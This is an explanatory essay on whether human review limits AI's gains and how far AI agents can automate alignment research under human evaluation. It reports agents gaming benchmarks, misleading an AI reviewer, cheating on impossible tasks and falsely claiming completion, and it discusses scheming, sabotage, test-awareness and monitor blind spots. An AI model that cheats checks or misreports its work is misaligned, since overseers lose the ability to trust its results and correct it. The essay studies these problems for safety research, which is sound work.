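Human review can slow work down and also make it less accurate. Suppose a firm's AI makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 95 right. A reviewer corrects three of the five mistakes but also overturns five of the right answers. The firm has paid for the review, and only 93 decisions are now right.

Recchia and colleagues' volunteers had this problem when they questioned an AI and then scored lower than it did alone. A well-known older example is a trial Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and the rest with only their usual sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

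The trial shows that doctors can get little benefit from using an AI that diagnoses better than they do. It doesn't show that hospitals should have replaced their doctors, because the researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, and someone had already picked out the relevant facts for each written case.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but cases where the AI is better have presumably become more common since.

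Where an AI is better than people at a task, people can judge its record over many decisions instead of correcting them one by one, but they have to measure that record under realistic conditions. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Before a hospital lets an AI overrule its doctors, it should record both sets of answers on its own patients and check which were right.

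### Approving rules instead of actions

Some work moves too fast for anyone to review each action. A trading program can place thousands of orders before a person has read the first. A program that defends a computer network may have only seconds to disconnect an infected machine before the infection spreads.

When software acts too fast for people to review each action, they approve rules and limits in advance. A bank decides which assets its trading program may trade, how much it may hold, and at what loss it must stop. A hospital's security team might let its software disconnect any office laptop but require a person's consent before it disconnects equipment in intensive care. Approving such a rule can take weeks without slowing the work, because one approval covers millions of actions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear reactors already work this way, with narrow automated tools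 doing the high-speed parts and people controlling the whole system.

Rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Programs that each stay within their own limits can still do damage together, so a market also needs limits that apply to everyone. American stock exchanges now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Regulators could write that rule without understanding every trading program, because they only had to choose a fall that the market could survive.

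A capable AI may also find ways around a limit. If a bank trains a program to make as much money as possible without losing more than a set amount in a day, the program could learn to delay losses until the next day.

The polyester company could use the same approach in its factory. Its engineers could approve a range of temperatures and let an AI adjust the tanks every second within that range, since the worst likely result is a spoiled batch. This wouldn't work for the landfill microbe, because no limit could stop it once it was loose.

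### When other steps are slower still

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, whatever people decide about oversight. Firms must reorganise, workers must change their habits, and regulators must be satisfied that risky uses are safe. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. If AI spreads as slowly, people have time to keep control of it without giving up much economic gain.

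"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having people review every AI action. It says that doing so "greatly diminishes the benefits of automation" and ends either in rubber-stamping or in losing to a less safe competitor. It favours audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

Chen and Stratton's projections support the opposite view, that review becomes the main constraint as AI improves. In their simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Woodruff worries that figures like these will lead firms to make review look faster, for instance by having one model approve another's work. Approval times would fall, but that wouldn't show that review had improved.

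Adding other slow steps to the formula shows that the two views are compatible. Suppose review takes 10% of the time, and another 30% goes on steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as training staff and waiting for regulators. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 2.5 times, and abolishing review would raise it only to about 3.3. Without the other slow steps, abolishing review would raise the speed-up from about 9 to about 111. Review therefore makes little difference while the steps around it are slow, but holds back more of the gains as the rest of the economy adapts. Medicine still has many other slow steps. Software has fewer, which is probably why its review queues are already long.

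AI research may be adapting faster than anything else, and so far review doesn't seem to have stopped it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A doubling also reveals little about review, since it would be possible even if review took nearly half of the original time. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

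Faster review wouldn't necessarily make people much better off, either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. Users may already have had about as many apps as they had time for.

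## How much alignment research can AI already do under human evaluation?

AI agents already speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and Jan Leike hoped they would speed up alignment research too. In 2022 he proposed building a "minimal viable product", an AI just capable and aligned enough to help people align stronger systems. It wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned either, because alignment research doesn't require acting in the outside world.

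The plan relies on the evaluation-generation gap, because people have to recognise good alignment ideas that AI produces. Leike wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. A search that wide can also select bad ideas that the judge wrongly rates highly, as in the polyester company example. Leike argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either. The main drawback he saw was that an AI able to speed up alignment research might speed up other AI research even more, though he expected other AI research to be automated anyway.

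David Lindner made a similar prediction about AIs trained with MONA, which learn only from an overseer's judgment of each step. He told Filan in 2025 that such an AI might not match one trained on results, but could go well past human level and be good enough to automate alignment research. He said he often reads a student's proposal and thinks somebody should definitely do it, although he would never have thought of it himself. The 2026 experiments didn't use MONA, and most relied more on a score than on anyone's judgment.

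### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining the method, and used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see every method's scores but not the test questions.

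For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one of them. If a method closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the geometric mean is 16%, while the ordinary average is 43%.

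| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model also tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8 times |
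| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
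| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on an additional benchmark that the agents had not been told about. Selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger when the researchers applied them, though these models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

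Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response from 1 (safe) to 10. These audits are a harder test because the agents hadn't been trying to improve the grade. They report that the best method against prompt injection lowered the average grade from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to 1. The best method against deception lowered it only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, although that method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

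Methods from the middle of the rankings did nearly as well as the winners in these audits. For deception, one did slightly better, with a grade of 5.4. This could mean that the later part of the search mostly improved benchmark scores rather than the models' behaviour. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they compared only four methods for each of two failures.

Most of the agents' ideas were refinements of published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For deception, the best agent and the best human researcher both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything it was told. People can easily follow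 this reasoning, so these methods were comprehensible as well as human-evaluable.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with the agents' 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. The participants earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training.

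The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Each of the agents' results is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage comes from luck and much of it probably comes from trying more things. But trying more things is the advantage Leike had in mind. If the tests are good, an idea that makes a model less deceptive is just as useful to a laboratory whether it came from insight or persistence.

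In another comparison, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference to the scores.

The experiment closest to Leike's plan used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect result in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best method used only about 2,400 examples.

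This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve its results in these audits, while Anthropic's full training had to address many other problems. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on an index of general capability.

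### What people had to get right first

The agents relied on good benchmarks that people had chosen. When the researchers gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. A repeat with jailbreaks had a similar result. An overseer who checked only the benchmark the team was given would have thought the work had gone well.

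People also had to anticipate how a model could look safer without being better. In a week-long experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, the method with the highest score, far above the eventual winner's, produced a model that refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this problem and automatically rejected methods that caused it.

The check for lost abilities was less strict. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method still passed because the test was too small for drops of that size to be statistically significant.

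The agents sometimes cheated. An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and identified cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, an agent made training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a winning method.

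These figures include only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to mention plans to cheat, but warns that the reasoning of future models may not.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

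An earlier experiment in 2026 dealt with a problem closer to the difficulties of overseeing advanced AI. Researchers study how much a strong model can learn when its only teacher is a weaker model that often gives wrong answers. They use this as a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves.

A method's success is measured by the share of the performance gap it recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student learns from the teacher instead and is right 70% of the time, the method has recovered half of the gap.

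In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, the student would be right about 65% of the time with the humans' result and about 79% of the time with the agents' result.

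The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. Some agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One method was to change a single answer and use the score to learn which answer was right. Limiting submissions didn't help unless the limit was very strict, because the agents used their submissions more carefully.

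The best method also worked on tasks in mathematics and coding, while another worked in mathematics but not in coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top-performing methods in Anthropic's full-scale training system, it raised the score by only half a point, which could have been due to chance. They suspect they implemented it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

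Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. This is good evidence for Leike's view that judging research is easier than doing it, at least when the research comes with a score. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are harder to check, and suggest training agents to make their work readable.

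In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that people's only meaningful role in this experiment was proposing research directions. The agents did progress faster when each started from a different direction. But in Chen and colleagues' later experiment, human ideas gave the agents no advantage, so people may already be losing that role for problems of this kind. Clark seems to overlook that people also played a more important role by choosing the problem and building a test that was fairly hard to cheat. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

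### Judging research proposals

Most research proposals don't come with a score, so somebody has to decide whether they are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make this decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

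Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments they were strongly confident about. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident in the verdict and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with these verdicts about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and most other models' results could plausibly have come from guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% when the two proposals addressed different research questions.

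The result reflects poorly on the models, but the 53% also counts against Leike and Lindner's expectation that people would be good at recognising promising proposals. The figure may understate researchers' ability, because one model wrote all the proposals and many were probably of similar quality, whereas Lindner was describing the occasional idea that is obviously excellent. As with the enzymes, a noisy judge can still pick out good work if there are enough proposals.

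The agents in the other two experiments did better than people at finding methods that worked, but they could see how each attempt had scored and adjust their approach. A model judging a proposal instead has to predict whether the research will be worthwhile. AI may therefore become an excellent experimenter well before anyone can trust it to decide which questions matter.

An agent's value also depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and she redoes it whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, delegating saves her time on average as long as she can check its work in less than 90 minutes. She could easily check whether a training run crashed in that time, but checking an argument about whether a new model is safe might take longer than writing the argument herself.

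### Research without a score

In most of these experiments, the AI's work could be checked against a score or a consensus among experts. Even TASTE, which comes closest to measuring judgment, left out proposals that researchers weren't confident about or scored too similarly, and these may have included the most original ones.

The experiments therefore don't show whether AI can discover a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, or one too rare for ordinary tests to catch. They also don't show whether AI can uncover information a model has but leaves out of its answers, forecast how future systems will behave, or weigh conflicting evidence about whether a system is safe to release. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Testing a fix for those would take much longer than half an hour, so alignment research could fall behind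 capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

Another version of Chen and colleagues' paper has a title that better reflects these limits, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated research is more dangerous where human judgment is flawed and errors go unnoticed. Researchers who share this concern see the results as useful engineering, but not as the main kind of work needed to align much stronger systems.

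Some critics argue that the tests themselves could stop working. In their view, no known training method reliably makes a model care about what is true in the world rather than what looks like success. A model that cared only about looking successful could score well on every benchmark in the table. One critic of Anthropic's methods adds that the company's checks for hidden misalignment depend heavily on models not yet being able to cover it up.

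Wen and colleagues would reply that handing measurable problems to AI frees people to work on vaguer ones, and that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would help people train AI for work that has no score. Both points seem right, but the second assumes that a method that works when researchers know the correct answers will also work when they don't. Wen and colleagues needed the correct answers to tell that their agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap, and people wouldn't have those answers if they were the weak teachers.

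## Would aligning much stronger systems need arguments people cannot follow?

People can prepare to judge an AI's work on problems whose answers they don't know by practising on problems whose answers they do. Carlsmith builds his 2025 case for automating alignment research largely on this idea. He would have AIs do a huge amount of the research that people can already check, and use it to make the rest checkable. Bowkis and colleagues think a plan like this could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive people.

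### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith proposes that people first build an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, rather than align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, in one step. This is his version of Leike's minimal viable product. He argues that building this AI safely can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself be such an AI. So if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build this AI, and it would do the remaining research much faster than they could.

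He divides alignment research into empirical, formal and conceptual research. People can check empirical research with experiments and formal research by its mathematics or logic, but they can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. Conceptual research includes working out how a future AI might become dangerous and choosing an overall strategy for preventing this.

Research can require great conceptual insight without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity required such insight, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. But a formal result can have a conceptual part. Suppose somebody proves that any AI meeting a certain definition of honesty will never mislead its users. Lean could check the proof, but people would have to decide whether the definition captures what they mean by honesty.

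Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. AI models are also unusually convenient to study, since researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and run experiments at computer speed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products will also have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, but he warns that their solutions may come too late if they automate AI research before biology.

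### Using experiments to improve judgment

Experiments can measure how well people judge hard questions with different kinds of help, though they can't settle a conceptual question. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and then asking physicists from other fields to use the AI to rediscover them. If some form of debate or critique reliably leads these physicists to the right results, that method may also help people judge work that nobody can check directly.

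He has similar ideas for less scientific subjects. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people catch them with an AI's help. They could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends, or build a simulated society and test predictions about its future by running the simulation.

Researchers could also study how an AI's abilities carry over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that its abilities would carry over to level 3. This evidence would be worthless if the AI deliberately behaved well only where people could check, so Carlsmith suggests that researchers also examine its reasoning and inner workings for signs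 of this.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build his expert-level AI researcher without any major conceptual advance that they can't test. The plan can sound circular, since people seem to need conceptual research to build the AI that will do conceptual research. He replies that engineers don't need to make great advances in physics to build an AI that can do physics. He concedes that deciding whether the AI researcher is safe to rely on is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into a single judgment of the risk.

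He also lists many ways the plan could fail:

- AIs may become dangerous before they can do alignment research at an expert level, though he thinks this unlikely.
- People may be unable to evaluate the research. An AI might play to their biases, cheat on their tests, or produce work they don't know what to make of.
- The AIs may be scheming, and may sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas.
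- Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few good examples and experts to train an AI well.
- Developers may not put in the tedious work that automating any particular job requires.
- People may get a good AI researcher but lack the time, computing power or staff to make enough use of it.
- No amount of research at the level of top human experts may be enough.

Carlsmith writes that he worries more directly about practical shortages of time, data and effort than about alignment research being too hard to automate in principle. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about evaluation, especially the judgment that Carlsmith concedes is partly conceptual.

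### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each somewhat more capable than the last. Each agent works with people to produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next one, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. The assessment might be a formal report or one person's judgment. It justifies releasing the new agent only if it shows a low risk and is calibrated, so that about one in 100 agents given a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming. If the new agent will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to check that research.

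They assume that the first agent isn't scheming. They also set aside the possibility that researchers fail to find a way to align the next agent and know it. They worry that researchers will fail but think they have succeeded.

The assessment depends on several hard-to-supervise tasks that lack clear criteria and that people tend to get wrong. One is judging what a test shows. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so researchers measure something else, such as how often the AI lies in a test, and have to decide how much this reveals about its behaviour when the stakes are real. They also have to combine results that may share the same errors, and decide which research to pursue and whether they have overlooked anything important.

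At first, people would make most of these judgments while agents ran the experiments. But even routine experiments involve some judgment. An agent looking for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, invent situations that might provoke them, and interpret what the model does. Later, agents would invent the measures of safety and write much of the assessment. People would then be more like a funding body reading reports from the scientists it pays. If an agent invented a flawed measure, the flaw would affect all later research that used it.

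Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, a model can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so it might recognize an AI-written test as a test from details a human reviewer wouldn't notice. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, with more hidden connections between the results. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow because they involve concepts people lack or patterns that an AI learned from an enormous amount of data.

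Only the last reason requires an argument that people can't understand. The other four could mislead people even if they understood every paper they read, so Bowkis and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on the most speculative part of their case.

They also cite evidence that agents already produce misleading work when a task is too hard. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time. In 29% of samples from a similar situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished. These failures were easy to catch because the testers knew that the tasks were impossible. The results show that agents will pass off bad work as good, but not that people would fail to notice in a real assessment.

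### No safe way to learn from mistakes

Scientists' mistakes are usually tolerable for a while, because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this process works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think it could fail badly in alignment. If an agent is wrongly assessed as safe, people may discover the mistake only after they have released the agent and it has done something catastrophic.

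Research on making AI more capable also involves fuzzy judgments, but people can find out fairly safely whether those judgments were right. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of research ideas, which are hard to judge in isolation, though good ones eventually lead to better benchmark scores. A developer that backs a bad idea wastes some time and computing power, and can then try another. But if a developer released a misaligned superintelligence, the resulting catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the training. If this difference persists, AI could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, and alignment could fail even though it was solvable in principle.

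The polyester company had the same problem with its landfill microbe, because it could only test the microbe fully by releasing it. Carlsmith agrees that people can't safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could. He thinks other experiments can still be useful, since he doesn't need to hand his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife to be confident that Bob won't stab him.

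This is a fair point about evidence in general, but people know a lot about how humans like Bob behave around knives and have no comparable record for AIs that could take over the world. An AI might also behave well in tests because it knows they are tests, which Carlsmith considers a crucial problem.

### Why neither kind of training is proven

If people can't rely on trial and error, they need agents that make these judgments well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train such agents and think both have serious gaps.

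A developer could train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over, which researchers call generalisation. Suppose people want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but can't reliably tell good designs from bad ones. They could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. An agent that does this well might learn what makes models honest. But if the existing tests only measure whether a model seems honest, the agent could predict every result correctly and still be useless for designing the experiments people want. To find out, people would need either to judge its designs, which they can't do reliably, or to have a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how the agent will behave, which nobody has yet.

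Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, gave 80,000 Hours an example from his work at DeepMind. In about 2022, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions and to avoid racist answers. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism in its answers but would write horribly racist poems. Models have improved enormously since then, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely too much on such generalisation.

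The other approach is scalable oversight, which often means splitting a hard task into easier parts. But some of the parts will still be hard to judge. For example, researchers may have to decide how much they can learn about a new agent from an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

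Debate has a further weakness, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours. When he was at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, but there was one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument for a false answer, with a mistake somewhere that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that an honest opponent should be able to point to it.

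Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks they could make any method of scalable oversight fail once AIs are too capable for people to supervise reliably, and says nobody has a good solution. Current models are a poor test of this because, according to Irving, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours.

### Ten reassuring papers

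The problem of combining evidence can arise even if every argument is simple and every paper is correct. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and then read ten papers that each report a reassuring result. Such a study has an 80% chance of being reassuring if the agent is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming, so each reassuring result halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%.

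Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI assistants behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, each study has an 80% chance of being reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. For a safe agent, the probability of ten reassuring results is still 0.8¹⁰. For a scheming agent, it is

0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰

Dividing this by 0.8¹⁰ gives odds of about 0.101 to 1, or a probability of about 9% that the agent is scheming. Researchers who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

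| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Going from ten papers to 100 makes almost no difference, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the shared assumption. Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers reduced the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, the ten papers would leave about a 1.1% chance of scheming. Having five papers rely on one assumption and five on another would also help. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, the chance of scheming falls to about 1.6%. Agents can easily produce more papers, but may be much worse at producing ones with different weaknesses, especially if the agents are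 all copies of one model.

The 9% also depends on what results the studies would give if the assumption were wrong. If they would always be reassuring, ten reassuring results out of ten would leave about a 34% chance of scheming. Even a safe agent should fail about two of the ten studies, so a perfect record would be a reason to suspect the studies.

People might respond by trusting AI-written papers less. That would slow research, because they would need many more papers to change their minds, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the error. If researchers assumed that each paper reduces the odds of scheming by a third instead of a half, they would still conclude from ten papers that the risk is only 1.7%, and from 100 that it is practically zero. To prevent the error, they would have to discount the papers as a group rather than one at a time.

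This is easy in the example because the researchers know which assumption the papers share and how likely it is to be wrong. In practice, they may know neither. Before 2008, banks similarly misjudged how many mortgages would default together because they based their estimates on years when house prices had mostly risen. Bowkis and colleagues add that three or more papers can be connected even if no two of them are. A new connection can also appear suddenly. For example, if the next agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

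### Rejecting, taking small steps and stopping

An optimist could reply that people don't have to recognise every good idea, because they can reject anything they can't follow and ask for something clearer. They can also refuse to release an agent until somebody shows that it is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous. This would work if at least one adequate approach is clear enough for people to judge, and if they don't accept a bad one that merely looks clear. But in the example of the ten papers, there is nothing obvious to reject, because every paper may be clear and correct and the mistake is in how people combine them.

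People may also struggle to decide which ideas are bad. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment, and still couldn't work out who was right even though both men were honest. But most of that argument was about systems that didn't exist yet, so it mainly shows how little people can settle by argument alone. That is a reason to be pessimistic about conceptual research and to begin with experiments, as Carlsmith proposes.

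Another reply is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so each assessment should be only slightly harder. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as the hope behind the whole plan. One reader of *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* found it encouraging that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases.

Even if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, after 20 steps the newest may be far more capable than its human overseers, and earlier agents will be making most of the judgments. People could still check whether each agent had good reasons to trust the next, but if the first agent relied on a false theory, all its successors might inherit that theory.

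Irving also told 80,000 Hours that he expects a "phase shift" once AIs pass human level, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. He compares this to training a Go program against one weak opponent, where the program learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and gets worse against strong players. He thinks a model already close to good behaviour might instead help train its successors to behave even better. He doesn't know which will happen, and says the companies have no strong argument that their methods will work.

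The simplest reply is that people can stop if an assessment shows too much risk. Stopping would deal with the case Bowkis and colleagues set aside, in which researchers know they have failed. But if the assessment wrongly indicated that the agent was safe, this option wouldn't help, because nobody would see a reason to stop.

Stopping may also be difficult even when people see the danger. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now, and that slowing down might take the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few countries. He thought it would be hard for any one of them to slow down alone. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research, because the research will still take time.

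### What would count as evidence?

To show that alignment needs an argument people can't evaluate, researchers would have to show that the argument is sound and that people can't tell it from a flawed version, even with plenty of time and the best available help. They would also have to show that no argument people could judge would work instead. This would be especially hard, because a simpler argument may exist that nobody has found.

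Nobody appears to have found a case where alignment needed an argument people couldn't follow. The closest may be the physics debates, in which people couldn't refute some false arguments. But the experimenters already knew the right answers, so nobody needed an argument they couldn't follow to find them. Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical model, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligence. The lack of a proof doesn't show that oversight would fail, so the question remains open. In the automated alignment experiments of 2026, people could understand the methods that worked.

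Nobody has found an alignment problem that requires arguments people cannot follow, but this isn't very reassuring because researchers have had little opportunity to find one. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but notes that the misaligned behaviour researchers have seen so far is the kind people can easily verify. To look for such a problem, researchers would need to study systems whose misbehaviour is hard to recognise, or imitate that situation with weaker judges.

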